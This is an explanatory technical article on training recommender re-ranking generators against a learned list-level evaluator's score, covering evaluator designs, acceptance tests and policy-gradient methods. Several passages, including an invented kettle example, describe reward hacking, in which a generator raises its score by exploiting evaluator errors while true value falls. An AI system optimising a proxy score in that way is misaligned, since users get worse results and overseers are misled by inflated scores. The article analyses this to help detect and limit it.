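# Training ranking policies on a learned evaluator's list-level score, and the risk of reward over-optimisation

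## What a list-level evaluator is and why it is used as a reward

A list-level evaluator is a machine-learning model that predicts how a user will respond to a complete ordered list of items, such as a page of products, a feed of videos or a set of search results. Shopping sites and video platforms train these models on past lists and users' responses to them. Since about 2020, several large platforms have also used the prediction as a reward, which a second model, the generator, learns to maximise when it builds lists. This lets a company improve its rankings without testing every idea on users. It also creates a risk of reward over-optimisation, in which the generator can learn to produce lists that score highly only because the evaluator's predictions for them are wrong.

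### Why a list is more than its items

A large platform has too many items to examine each one closely for every request. *Comprehensive List Generation for Multi-Generator Reranking* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that elaborate models are too slow for a large pool of candidates and simple models are not accurate enough. Platforms therefore work in stages, which *From Generation to Consumption* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. Retrieval, which the paper calls matching, cuts the catalogue down to items that fit the user's interests. Ranking sorts those items into an initial list, typically by giving each its own score, such as the predicted probability of a click. Re-ranking, the stage where evaluators and generators are used, turns that list into the one the user sees. *Generator and Critic* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2020), for example, re-ranks 50 candidate products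 into a page of 10.

How much an item adds to a list depends on the other items in it, so sorting by individual item scores may not produce the best list, and re-ranking can improve on it. Wei and colleagues give the example of a shopper who searches for "smart watch" and gets a page of almost identical watches. Each may deserve its high score on its own, but the second adds little to the first, and the tenth adds almost nothing.

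Items can also raise each other's value. In the decoy effect, a worse option makes a similar, better one more attractive. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, give the example of a customer undecided between a half-litre bottle of water at $1.19 and a coke at $1.99. When a quarter-litre bottle of water at $1.09 is added, the half-litre looks like a bargain, since the extra water costs only ten cents. They also looked for the effect in the logs of three search studies with 2,685 queries in all. They compared documents that had a similar but much less relevant neighbour within five positions with documents that had none, using a regression to control for rank, task and user. Documents with such a neighbour had higher odds of a click in all three datasets, by between 24% and 141%, and higher usefulness ratings. The raw click rates differed significantly in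 only one dataset, so the finding depends on the statistical controls, and no study had more than 50 participants.

The order of a list can affect how a user responds, even when the items stay the same. In *Revisit Recommender System in the Permutation Prospective*, Feng, Gong and colleagues (2021) report a case from real data in which one user saw the same items in two orders and responded to only one of the orders. They suggest that placing a more expensive item first made the cheaper one after it more tempting.

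A model that takes an item's neighbours into account can still produce a poor ranking if the system then sorts by its scores. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2021) explain in *GRN* that sorting changes the neighbours on which each score was based. Suppose a model gives four items, in their initial order, scores of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Sorting moves the fourth item to second place and the second to last. The loss can be large. In *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization*, Qiu, Hua and colleagues (2026) built a simulation with ten candidates per request, few enough to check every order. The order that was best when they ignored interactions between items achieved only 75.9% of the best possible page score. They wrote those interactions into the simulator themselves, so the figure does not estimate the loss on a real site.

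### Lists that no user has seen

Ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If the system must also choose the ten from a hundred candidates, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible lists, and it shows only one. *RewardRank* (Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) calls the lists that users saw factual and all the others counterfactual. In its illustration, a search for "laptop bag" returns five bags, which have 120 possible orders. The log contains three of these orders, and nobody knows how users would have responded to the other 117. Real logs usually contain even fewer orders per request, because most requests are unique and produce only one.

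An evaluator fills this gap by generalising from the logged lists. It takes a request *c* (the user, the circumstances and the candidate items) and a list *x*, and returns a single number *r*(*c*, *x*), called the list-level score. Training fits this score to recorded outcomes, such as whether the user bought anything or how many minutes they watched. Some evaluators output the score directly, while others combine predictions for each item in its context. The score should come close to the list's true value *v*(*c*, *x*), which is the average response users would give if the platform showed them the list.

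The generator, written π, selects and orders the items. Ideally its training would maximise the average true value of the lists it produces, which is how Bhatt and colleagues state the goal. Since *v* is unknown for nearly every list, training maximises the average score instead:

J(π) = E[*r*(*c*, *x*)],

where the average E runs over requests *c* and over the lists *x* that the generator produces for them. Qiu and colleagues write the objective in this form and keep the evaluator fixed while the generator learns. Replacing *v* with *r* makes the problem solvable, and it carries every error in *r* into the objective.

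### Two uses of one score

The simpler use of the score is to select a list at serving time, when a user's request arrives. One or more generators propose several finished lists, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Zhang and colleagues define their evaluator's task this way, and *SWIM* (2026) applies the same rule, scoring each list by its contribution to the user's whole session.

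The other use is in training, where the score is the reward that teaches the generator to produce high-scoring lists by itself. Papers on this use often call the evaluator a reward model, and *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026) describes the two as conceptually equivalent. In *ReAlign*, the evaluator guides the training, and the generator builds the list at serving time.

Some systems use the evaluator both to train the generator and to choose which list to show. Wei and colleagues train the generator on the evaluator's score, then use the evaluator to score the generator's list and the original order, and show whichever scores higher. In *MetaStrategy* (2026), a large language model controls one of several competing generators. The model earns a reward when the evaluator selects its generator's list, plus further credit for the list's rank among its competitors and its margin over an existing production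 generator.

Searching with the evaluator for every request is slow. On logs from a large content feed, Qiu and colleagues compared their trained generator with a search that builds each page step by step and keeps the partial pages that the evaluator scores highest. The widest search made 3,473 evaluator calls and took about 31 milliseconds per page, while the generator made no calls and took 0.075 milliseconds. A second evaluator, which neither method had used, also scored the generator's pages slightly higher, at 13.92% above the logged pages against 13.65% for the search.

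A wrong evaluator score can do more damage as a training reward than when it is used to select among proposed lists. Selection can pick an overrated list only if a generator has proposed it, whereas training moves the generator towards overrated lists, including ones that no earlier system would have proposed.

### Why not ask users, or reuse old labels?

The most direct way to find out which lists work is to show them to users. Huzhang, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank*, call this the ideal approach but reject it as too risky and costly, because repeated failed trials would hurt both customers and revenue. Wei and colleagues add that learning a good policy from real responses takes millions of samples. An evaluator supplies samples far faster, at roughly nine microseconds per score based on the search times above. The final check is still done on live traffic,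 with an online A/B test that gives one group of users the new system and another group the old one. Huzhang and colleagues regard this test as the only gold standard.

A cheaper alternative is an offline metric, computed from the log without any new users. The standard one is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It gives each item credit for the response it received in the log, *y* (for instance 1 for a click and 0 for none), and discounts the credit by the item's position in the new order:

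DCG = Σ (2^*y* − 1) / log₂(1 + position).

Dividing a list's DCG by the highest DCG that any order of its items could reach gives a number between 0 and 1. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the metric has worked well in practice because clicked items are usually relevant and users attend most to the top of a list.

NDCG's weakness is that it scores a new order using responses to the old one. For example, a user might click the cheaper of two items when the more expensive one is ahead of it, but ignore lists that put the cheaper one first. If these items take the top two positions and the cheaper one gets the only click, the order that worked has an NDCG of 0.63. Moving the cheaper item to the top raises NDCG to 1.0, even though this user ignores lists in that order. NDCG also gets no information from lists without a click or purchase, whereas an evaluator can learn from them which lists fail.

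Huzhang and colleagues showed that a ranking method can have a much lower NDCG than another and still produce more purchases. Their simulator generated purchases from 15-item lists using a known rule that favoured variety. A conventional method that sorts items by learned scores reached an NDCG of 0.977 and an expected 5.59 purchases per list. A generator trained on an evaluator's score reached an NDCG of 0.812 and 6.30 purchases per list.

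### How a score changes a generator

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards rather than correct answers, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next choice. The generator is such a policy. Given the request and the items already placed, it assigns a probability to every remaining candidate, places one, and repeats until the list is full. The probability of the whole list, π(*x* | *c*), is the product of the probabilities assigned to the chosen items at each step.

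Training often begins with supervised pre-training, in which the generator learns to reproduce logged lists before it is trained on any reward. Yan and Li include this stage because reward-based training can be unstable from a random start. Pre-training also makes the generator's first lists in reward-based training resemble those the evaluator learned from.

A policy gradient is a common way to bring in the reward. The generator draws lists at random according to its own probabilities, and the evaluator scores them. The training procedure then makes the choices in a list more likely if its score beat a baseline *b*, such as the average score, and less likely if it did not. In symbols, the parameters move in the direction

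∇J = E[(*r*(*c*, *x*) − *b*) ∇ log π(*x* | *c*)],

where ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Nobody has to know the right list. The procedure needs only a score for each list it happens to try, and it takes that score as correct.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here the trained policy from its starting point π₀:

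KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*x*) log(π(*x*) / π₀(*x*)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the starting policy gives two lists a 50% probability each, a policy that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.37, and one that always produces the same list has a divergence of 0.69. Training can subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so that a large change in the policy raises the reward only if it also raises the score by a large amount. Qiu and colleagues use a variant that penalises distance from the current round's generator. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists such constraints among the strategies against reward hacking in image generators.

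### From 2020 to 2026

Much of the early work came from Alibaba. In March 2020 Huzhang and colleagues, working on AliExpress search, reported that a generator trained against an evaluator raised the conversion rate by more than 2% in A/B tests. Two months later Wei and colleagues reported 5.5% more orders and 4.3% more sales by value in a month-long test. In 2021 a team at Alibaba's Taobao app published two systems, one for each use of the score. The first searched for candidate lists and used the evaluator to select one, which raised page views by 11.0%. The second, GRN, trained its evaluator first and then its generator by policy gradient, with a gain of 5.2%. *JDRec* (2022) also optimised the expected utility of the whole sequence, using a reward that combined clicks with other feedback such as orders.

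By 2025, researchers disagreed about how many models a re-ranker needs. Yang and colleagues, at the video platform Kuaishou, argued for several generators that each propose a list for the evaluator to choose from. *GoalRank* (2025) argued for a single large generator, supported by a theorem that for any combination of small generators and an evaluator, some sufficiently large generator can come closer to the optimal policy. The theorem is about what such a generator could represent and does not show that training will find it. According to *DeGRe* (2026), GoalRank still uses a learned reward model to construct the policy that its generator learns from.

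The generative re-rankers of 2026 still depend on a learned evaluator. *Reasoning While Recommending* (2026) pre-trains an evaluator on past interactions and then trains the generator to maximise the expected reward. *Next-Scale Generative Reranking* (2026), from the Chinese services platform Meituan, freezes the evaluator and trains the generator on how each of its lists scores relative to slightly altered versions. Two systems from November 2026, one by Yan and Li and the other by Qiu and colleagues, both derive their training targets from learned scores, but by different methods.

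### When a high score is wrong

Suppose a shop's logs show that a kettle sells better next to a similar, more expensive one. List A is the page the shop has shown for years. List B adds one expensive kettle beside the popular model. List C surrounds the popular model with nine expensive, nearly identical kettles, a page that no earlier system produced. The evaluator extrapolates from one expensive kettle to nine and gives List C the highest score, but shoppers would find the page useless. The table gives invented figures, in purchases per 100 showings. The shares come from an update rule that Qiu and colleagues use for a reward with a KL penalty, applied here to whole lists.

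| | Score | True value | Share at the start | Share after training, strong KL penalty | Share after training, weak KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 10 | 10 | 70% | 43% | 0% |
| List B | 12 | 12 | 29% | 49% | 7% |
| List C | 15 | 6 | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| Average score | | | 10.6 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| Average true value | | | 10.5 | 10.7 | 6.4 |

Under the strong penalty, the average score and the average true value both rise, but the true value rises much less. Under the weak penalty, the score climbs further while the true value drops well below where it began, so a team that watched only the average score would prefer the weak penalty. Both are cases of reward over-optimisation, which means optimising a learned score so hard that it rises faster than the true value, or rises while the true value falls.

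The growth of List B is a real improvement, but the growth of List C is exploitation, or reward hacking, because the generator's score rises through the evaluator's errors rather than better lists. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where a policy exploits spurious correlations in its reward model. In ranking, Huzhang and colleagues warned in 2020 that an evaluator may not generalise to lists very different from its data, and added a third model to keep the generator's lists close to the logged ones.

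## Building and testing the evaluator

Whether an evaluator overrates a page like List C depends largely on its design. Its designers choose which outcome it predicts, how it represents the items and their order, and how it calculates a single score from them. Each choice limits the effects that a generator trained on the score can learn, and each can introduce its own errors.

### Choosing the outcome

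Clicks are the easiest outcome to predict because they are common, but a shop cares more about purchases, which are rare. Huzhang and colleagues had two weeks of AliExpress logs with roughly 100 million displayed lists and a million purchases. They trained one network to predict both clicks and purchases, so that the shared layers could learn from the clicks as well.

Video platforms usually want the evaluator to predict watch time. A few very long views can dominate the training error, and according to *SWIM* this usually makes predicting watch time directly unstable. SWIM divides watch time into ranges, predicts the probability of each range, and averages the ranges' typical values, weighted by those probabilities. If the ranges stand for 5, 30 and 120 seconds and their predicted probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is 24 seconds.

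Yan and Li (2025), in *SurvEval*, use weighted logistic regression instead. The model outputs a number *f* for each item, and training minimises

−[*Y* log σ(*f*) + log(1 − σ(*f*))], with σ(*f*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)),

where *Y* is the recorded outcome, such as seconds watched. Averaged over many views, this loss is lowest when e^*f* equals the average of *Y*, so the evaluator takes e^*f* as its estimate.

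Most platforms want several outcomes at once. SurvEval estimates each outcome with its own head, a small output layer on top of a shared network, and adds the estimates together using importance weights that the company sets by hand. In tests on KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, Yan and Li gave equal weights to watch time, likes, follows and comments. Outcomes with equal weights can still affect the score unequally, because units matter too. Unless the designers rescale the outcomes, recording watch time in seconds rather than minutes multiplies its contribution to the score by sixty. The model also learns a separate set of weights during training, but these only balance the heads' prediction errors and do not reflect what the company values.

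The choice of outcome also defines the true value. If an evaluator predicts clicks perfectly, a generator trained on it may fill pages with misleading thumbnails because people click on them. Users would be worse off, but this would not be reward over-optimisation, because the score and the true value would agree. The company would have to choose a different outcome, since a more accurate evaluator would not help.

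### Encoding the items and their order

The AliExpress evaluator processes a list from top to bottom with an LSTM, a network that updates a running summary at each item. Its prediction for each item depends on the item, the request, and the summary of the list down to that position. Most later evaluators use a transformer, a network in which each item's representation can draw directly on those of the other items. A plain transformer ignores order, so designers attach a position embedding to each item, a vector that marks its place in the list.

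These designs differ in which neighbours can affect an item. In the AliExpress evaluator, only items higher up the page can. The summary starts from an encoding of all the candidates, so it carries some information about what else is available, but none about where the lower items will go. In the decoy example, if the quarter-litre bottle of water sits below the half-litre one, its position cannot raise the half-litre bottle's predicted sales, even though a real shopper might read down the page and then look back up.

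SWIM imposes the same restriction on a transformer, with a mask that hides later items from each prediction. This suits a feed that shows one video at a time. The reward model in ReAlign has no such mask, so every item can affect the predictions for all the others. That is more realistic for a page that the user sees all at once. In a one-at-a-time feed, however, it allows the prediction for the first video to depend on the fifth, which the user has not reached. Any such pattern in the logs must come from how the old system chose its lists, and it may disappear when a new generator chooses them.

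A better architecture can't make up for comparisons that are missing from the log. The log usually holds only one order per request, so the evaluator has to learn the effect of order by comparing different requests with different items. The old system also tended to put the items it rated highest at the top, so it is hard to tell whether an item did well because of its quality or its position. KuaiRand is useful because Kuaishou inserted random videos into users' feeds, which breaks the link between rating and position for those videos.

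### Adding up item predictions

The AliExpress evaluator predicts the probability *p*ᵢ that the customer buys the item in position *i*, given that item and the ones above it. The score is the sum:

*r*(*c*, *x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ).

Training uses cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* when the customer bought the item and −log(1 − *p*) when the customer did not, where *p* is the model's predicted probability of a purchase. A purchase that the model gave a 1% chance produces a loss of 4.6, and one it gave a 50% chance produces a loss of 0.7. The full loss adds the same term for clicks, multiplied by a constant that the designers set according to how much more common clicks are than purchases.

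If every *p*ᵢ is right, the sum is exactly the expected number of purchases, even when buying one item makes the customer less likely to buy another. The sum does not determine the chance that the customer buys anything. Suppose two items each have a 10% chance of a sale. If the same customers want both, 10% of pages lead to a purchase, and if different customers want them, 20% do. The score is 0.2 in both cases. That is acceptable for AliExpress, which measures purchases per customer, but it would be misleading for a search engine meant to give each user at least one good result.

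Errors in the item scores also add up, so an evaluator that overestimates each of 15 items by 0.01 overestimates the list by 0.15. But engineers can see which item a suspicious list score comes from, and the generator can receive a separate reward for each item it places.

### Predicting the whole list at once

RewardRank's reward model predicts the list's outcome directly. It adds an extra token, the summary token, to the items that enter the transformer. The transformer's output for this token, *z*, can draw on every item and position, and one final layer with weights *w* turns it into the score:

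*r*(*c*, *x*) = σ(*w* · *z*).

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the user clicked on anything, Bhatt and colleagues train this output with cross-entropy. For a quantity such as minutes streamed, they suggest squared error. The form can represent outcomes that a sum cannot, including the chance of at least one click, and it does not depend on users reading in any particular order.

A list-level model gets a weaker training signal than an item-level model, because a page of ten products supplies only one label instead of ten. Bhatt and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary head that predicts the response to each item, hypothesising that this extra task will improve the prediction for the list. The reward still comes only from the summary token, and the architecture doesn't force the list and item predictions to agree. Comparing them is an easy way to detect some errors. The chance of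 at least one click can't exceed the sum of the items' click chances, so if a list scores 0.6 while its item predictions add up to 0.3, at least one of the predictions must be wrong.

The evaluator in *Reasoning While Recommending*, called EGLR after the full model, also has an item-wise head and a list-wise head, but either can supply the reward. The list-wise head produces what the paper calls a global prediction and is trained on a quantity for the whole list, such as total session duration. The loss has the same form as SurvEval's, but EGLR uses the output between 0 and 1 as the score, whereas SurvEval converts it back into the original units. For a list with average value *m*, the best output under this loss is *m* / (1 + *m*), so lists worth 10 and 20 minutes would score 0.909 and 0.952. The better list still scores higher, but doubling the value raises the score by less than 5%.

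EGLR's published experiments did not use this list-wise score as the reward. They used DCG, the position-discounted sum behind NDCG, with the item-wise predictions in place of logged responses. The results are therefore evidence about rewards built from item predictions, not about the global prediction. The discount also changes the generator's objective. The item-wise head already accounts for position, so the discount counts it twice. For example, a list whose two items have predicted click chances of 0.30 and 0.10 has 0.40 expected clicks, while a list with chances of 0.20 and 0.22 has 0.42. The formula nevertheless scores the first list higher, at 0.276 against 0.253.

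### Weighting items by the chance of being seen

An item can be valuable only if the user gets to it. SurvEval and the reward model in ReAlign build this into the score. Each multiplies an item's value *v*ₜ, meaning the expected response from a user who sees it, by the probability *p*ₜ that the user reaches position *t*:

*r*(*c*, *x*) = Σ *p*ₜ *v*ₜ.

To obtain the reaching probabilities, the evaluator predicts an exit probability *h*ₜ for each position, which is the chance that a user who has reached that item goes no further. The user always reaches the first item, so *p*₁ = 1. After that,

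*p*ₜ = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) ⋯ (1 − *h*ₜ₋₁).

Statisticians call this a survival model because the same calculation gives the chance that a patient survives several years in a row. If a user leaves after the third of ten videos, training treats the first two positions as decisions to continue and the third as an exit, and ignores the other seven. If a user watches all ten, every position counts as a decision to continue.

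The table shows a worked example for a list of three items with values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The true exit probability is 0.2 after the first item and 0.3 after the second. The faulty evaluator has every number right except the first exit probability, which it estimates at 0.1.

| Position | Item value | True chance of reaching it | True contribution | Predicted chance of reaching it | Predicted contribution |
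|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.168 | 0.63 | 0.189 |
| Total | | | 0.988 | | 1.049 |

The single error raises the score by 0.061 because it increases the contribution of every later item. An error of the same size in the second exit probability would add only 0.024, since only one item comes after it. A generator could therefore raise its score by opening its lists with items whose exit probability the evaluator underestimates, even if the evaluator's estimate of every item's value is correct. In a long feed, the first position affects many more items than it does here.

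The form naturally accounts for the order of items. If the exit probabilities stayed the same and the items appeared in reverse, the true total would fall from 0.988 to 0.900. The form also assumes that people start at the top and move down without skipping. Yan and Li leave other browsing patterns to future work, although shoppers who scan a grid of products may well browse in those other ways.

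Another weakness is that platforms rarely record where a user stopped looking. On KuaiRand, Yan and Li place the exit at the point after which all play times fall below a threshold. A user who quickly skips the last five videos in search of something better therefore counts as having left before them. On Avito, a dataset of search pages with advertisements, they place the exit at the last clicked ad. If someone reads the whole page and clicks only the second ad, the training data treats the ads below it as unseen, so the lack of clicks on them does not lower their estimated value. These errors tend to offset each other on the logged lists, because the estimated probabilities of reaching an item are too low and the estimated values are too high, but they may not do so on a new generator's lists.

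In SurvEval's tests, its evaluator beat the strongest earlier one, with an NDCG of 0.852 against 0.845 on KuaiRand and 0.745 against 0.737 on Avito. For ReAlign, Yan and Li tested the reward model with parts removed. Removing the exposure part, by giving every position the same reaching probability, lowered NDCG on KuaiRand from 0.855 to 0.834. Using one head for all outcomes lowered it to 0.849. The larger drop is weaker evidence for the exposure part than it looks, because without that part, order can affect the score only through the item values, so a metric that rewards good ordering was likely to fall.

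### Value over a session

People who watch short videos do not notice where one request ends and the next begins. SWIM therefore learns from whole sessions. Its inputs include what happened earlier in the session, and its score is

*r*(*c*, *x*) = Σ (*q*₀ *q*₁ ⋯ *q*ₜ₋₁) *v*ₜ.

Here *q*₀ is the probability that the user reaches this request, and each later *q*ₜ is the probability that the user continues after item *t*, which is one minus the exit probability. SWIM sets *q*₀ to 1 because the request has already arrived when the platform chooses a list. This cannot change which list scores highest, because *q*₀ depends on the earlier part of the session and would multiply every candidate's score equally.

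The score counts only the items in the current list, so it is narrower than the phrase "session value" suggests. SWIM learns the probability that the user continues past the last item, but the formula doesn't use it. If the last video leads the user to keep watching for another hour after the list ends, the score doesn't include that hour. A generator trained on this score would not be directly rewarded for making the user want the next list.

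SWIM also generalises the worked example by proving that an error in a continuation probability changes the score in proportion to the value of everything later in the list. The paper uses this result to criticise CAVE, the evaluator that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. CAVE splits exits into a part driven by the user's interest and a random part, and it models the random part with a Weibull curve, which has only two parameters. With this curve, the exit probability can rise steadily with position, fall steadily or stay constant, but it cannot jump at the fourth video and then drop back. SWIM estimates each position separately, so it can fit any pattern. The paper accepts that CAVE's restriction may help when real exits are smooth, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data.

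On RecFlow, a public dataset from a working recommendation system, SWIM reached an NDCG of 0.203 against 0.196 for CAVE. Removing the survival weighting lowered SWIM's NDCG to 0.195, removing the session history to 0.198, and removing *q*₀ to 0.201. Kuaishou then replaced CAVE with SWIM for 5% of the traffic on its main feed for seven days. Time spent in the app rose by 0.35%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27% to 0.42%. In that test SWIM only chose among about 70 lists that existing generators had proposed, so the gain does not show how accurate the score would remain on lists from a generator trained to maximise it.

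### Scoring competing lists together

All the evaluators so far give a list the same score whatever it competes against. *FlashEvaluator* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores all the proposed lists for a request in one pass. The model encodes each distinct item once, assembles these encodings into lists and summarises each list. The summaries then interact before the model produces the scores, so a list's score can change when one of its competitors changes.

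FlashEvaluator's main benefit is speed. With 50 lists per request on Kuaishou, it cut response time by 44% and more than doubled the number of requests handled per second compared with Kuaishou's existing system. That system scored lists one after another, so scoring separate lists in parallel might achieve part of the same gain.

Feng and colleagues train the scores *s*₁, …, *s*_K of the K competing lists with a softmax loss,

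−log(e^(*s*_y) / Σ e^(*s*ₖ)),

where *y* marks the best list. Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Two lists with scores of 2 and 1 produce the same loss as two lists with scores of 102 and 101. This protects training against changes that affect all lists equally, such as a holiday when everyone watches more, and the paper proves that an evaluator trained with squared error lacks this protection. The proof offers no such guarantee for errors that favour particular lists, and those are the errors that a generator can exploit.

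The scores also lose their units, so a score of 5 does not mean five clicks. They cannot show that every proposed list is poor, and they cannot be meaningfully compared across requests. A training reward based on them would therefore have to compare scores within a group of lists for the same request.

A more basic limitation is that the labels in the paper's offline recommendation experiments contain no information about how to arrange items. The experiments rate each list by how many of its items had a positive response in the log, and label the list with the highest count as the correct answer. All 720 orders of the same six items therefore get the same rating, and when lists tie, the label goes to the one that comes first in the set. An evaluator trained this way can learn which items to include, but it needs other labels to learn the effects of order, even though its architecture can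 represent them.

### Acceptance tests

The offline results above mostly come from letting an evaluator choose or order items and computing NDCG from the logged responses. This is a weak test because users gave those responses to the old order, not the new one. The figures also depend heavily on how researchers prepare the data. On KuaiRand, CAVE has an NDCG of 0.845 in SurvEval and 0.731 in SWIM, so figures can be meaningfully compared only within one paper.

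Item-level metrics can mislead even when they are computed on newly collected responses. Huzhang and colleagues compared three strategies on live traffic by measuring how reliably each scored purchased items above the unpurchased items in the same list. One strategy did best on this measure on all four days, yet its conversion rate was 7% to 10% below the baseline. They explain that a strategy can do well on the measure by showing one attractive item among irrelevant ones. Nobody buys the irrelevant items, so the low scores it gives them look correct.

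They therefore set three minimum requirements for the evaluator itself:

- It should score a logged list above the same list in reverse.
- It should score a logged list above a random order of the same items.
- When two lists had different outcomes, such as a purchase and no purchase, it should score the more successful one higher.

The evaluator was right almost 100% of the time on the reversed and random orders, and 87.34% of the time on lists with different outcomes.

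An evaluator that fails these tests is unfit for use, but passing them is only weak evidence that an evaluator is good. No user responded to the reversed or random orders, so it is an assumption that the logged order is better. AliExpress already had a mature ranking system, which would tend to put strong items first. An evaluator could pass by learning that strong items usually come first, without learning how items affect each other.

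The comparison of lists with different outcomes rests on real behaviour, but the two lists probably come from different requests. The evaluator could then succeed by recognising which customers were ready to buy, regardless of the order of the products. The 87.34% figure is also hard to interpret. Purchases depend partly on chance, so even a perfect evaluator would score below 100%, by an unknown amount.

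Most importantly, the tests use ordinary lists, while a generator is trained to produce lists with exceptionally high scores. In a simulation, Huzhang and colleagues found that their final generator did about as well as drawing 500 random lists and keeping the one the evaluator scored highest. On average, such a list falls in the top 0.2% by evaluator score. If an evaluator badly overrated one list in every thousand, it would be right about 99.9% of the random lists in a test, but the overrated lists could make up half of that top 0.2%.

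An evaluator can also be less accurate on lists unlike its training data. Huzhang and colleagues showed this with a small task in which a simple rule gave every ordering of 30 items a true score. They trained a model on orderings from a biased sampling method, then measured its errors on new orderings from the same method and on orderings sampled without the bias. The errors were larger on the unbiased orderings, so testing only on held-out data from the biased method would have overstated the model's accuracy.

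Their main simulation shows how optimisation affects the evaluator's accuracy. The evaluator predicted 5.59 purchases per list for a conventional ranking method, and the true figure was 5.54. For a generator trained on the evaluator's score, the evaluator predicted 7.36 and the true figure was 6.96. The generator's lists were much better, but the overestimate grew from 0.05 to 0.40, and only about 80% of the predicted improvement was real. By the definition used here, this is mild reward over-optimisation.

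The evaluator was still useful for comparing methods. Across all pairs of methods in the simulation, it identified the better one about 90% of the time, compared with 27% for NDCG. However, it had an advantage that real evaluators lack, because its 300,000 training lists were selected uniformly at random from the 1,000 items. This gives much better coverage than a working shop's logs, which contain only the lists that an earlier ranking system showed to customers.

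## Training the ranking policy on the evaluator's score

A platform with an evaluator it is willing to use must still turn the score into a training signal for the generator. This is hard mainly because the evaluator gives one score for the whole list, while the generator makes a separate choice at every position. A low score for a list of ten products therefore does not show which product was the mistake.

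The basic policy gradient does little about this. It multiplies the update for every choice in a list by the same quantity, the list's score minus a baseline. Suppose a generator arranges a kettle, a toaster and a mug at random. The evaluator gives 1.0 to the order kettle, toaster, mug and 1.4 to the order kettle, mug, toaster. The four orders that start with another product average 0.9, so the average of all six is 1.0, which we use as the baseline. If the generator samples kettle, toaster, mug, the update is zero, although the kettle was a good first choice and the toaster was the wrong product to put after it. If it samples kettle, mug, toaster, both choices get the same credit of 0.4. Over many samples, the updates average out to the right direction. In a long list, however, the credit for each choice also varies with all the other random choices, so training needs a great many samples.

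### Comparing a choice with other endings

One remedy is to use a different baseline at each position. In the example, once the kettle is first, the baseline for second place is 1.2, the average score of the two orders that begin with the kettle. Putting the toaster second gives a list that scores 0.2 below this baseline, so the toaster becomes less likely in second place, while the mug becomes more likely because its list scores 0.2 above it.

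Huzhang and colleagues use this idea in EG-Rerank, the training method they built for AliExpress. At each partial list *s*ₜ, the current generator completes the list *k* times at random. The average result, V(*s*ₜ), becomes the baseline for the choice at position *t*, and the credit for that choice, called its advantage, is

*A*ₜ = (*G*ₜ − V(*s*ₜ)) / σ(*s*ₜ).

Here *G*ₜ is the sum of the evaluator's purchase probabilities from position *t* to the end of the list that the generator actually built, and σ is the standard deviation of that sum across the sampled completions. The sum can omit the items above position *t* because the AliExpress evaluator predicts each purchase using only the item and those above it, so later choices cannot change earlier predictions. If the evaluator made one prediction for the complete list, *G*ₜ would have to be the full score, as in the kettle example.

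EG-Rerank then updates the generator with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one batch of lists can move a policy. Let ρₜ be the probability that the generator now gives to the chosen item, divided by the probability it gave when it sampled the list. Training minimises

L = −E[min(ρₜ *A*ₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ₜ)],

where "clip" holds ρₜ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an item that had a 30% chance when the generator sampled it gets no further push from a good result once its chance reaches 36%. The next batch starts from the new probability, so clipping slows the generator down without limiting how far it eventually moves. EG-Rerank+, the version with the third model mentioned in the first section, discourages such drift.

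PPO normally trains a second network to predict the baseline, whereas EG-Rerank uses sampled completions. Huzhang and colleagues compared the two in their simulation. Standard PPO reached an evaluator score of 7.10 and a true value of 6.78 purchases per list, compared with 7.36 and 6.96 for EG-Rerank. The true value rose by 0.18, about two-thirds of the 0.26 rise in evaluator score. EG-Rerank therefore produced better lists, but the evaluator overestimated their value by 0.40, compared with 0.32 for standard PPO.

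### Crediting an item for its effect on others

An expensive kettle that nobody buys can still earn its place by making the kettle beside it look cheap. GRN, by Feng and colleagues, gives the generator a reward that includes this effect. Its evaluator processes the list in both directions, so an item can change the predictions for products above it as well as below it. The reward for an item has two parts. The self reward is the evaluator's predicted chance that the user responds to the item. The differential reward is the change that the item causes in the total prediction for the other items. Added together, they equal the total with the item minus the total without it:

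reward(*i*) = Σ *p*ⱼ(*x*) − Σ *p*ⱼ(*x* without *i*).

Suppose a page contains a popular kettle, an expensive kettle and a mug, with predicted purchase chances of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.04. Without the expensive kettle, the popular kettle's chance falls to 0.07 and the mug's stays at 0.04. The expensive kettle's reward is therefore 0.04, made up of its own 0.01 and the 0.03 it adds to the popular kettle. A product with a purchase chance of 0.03 and no effect on the others would get a smaller reward, even though customers would buy it three times as often.

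Training multiplies each item's reward by the logarithm of the probability with which the generator chose it, and adjusts the generator to increase the sum of these products. This gives every choice its own signal, but it also means that the evaluator's errors enter the rewards of particular items. If the evaluator wrongly predicts that a ninth expensive kettle will help the popular one as much as the first did, the ninth kettle's reward will be too high.

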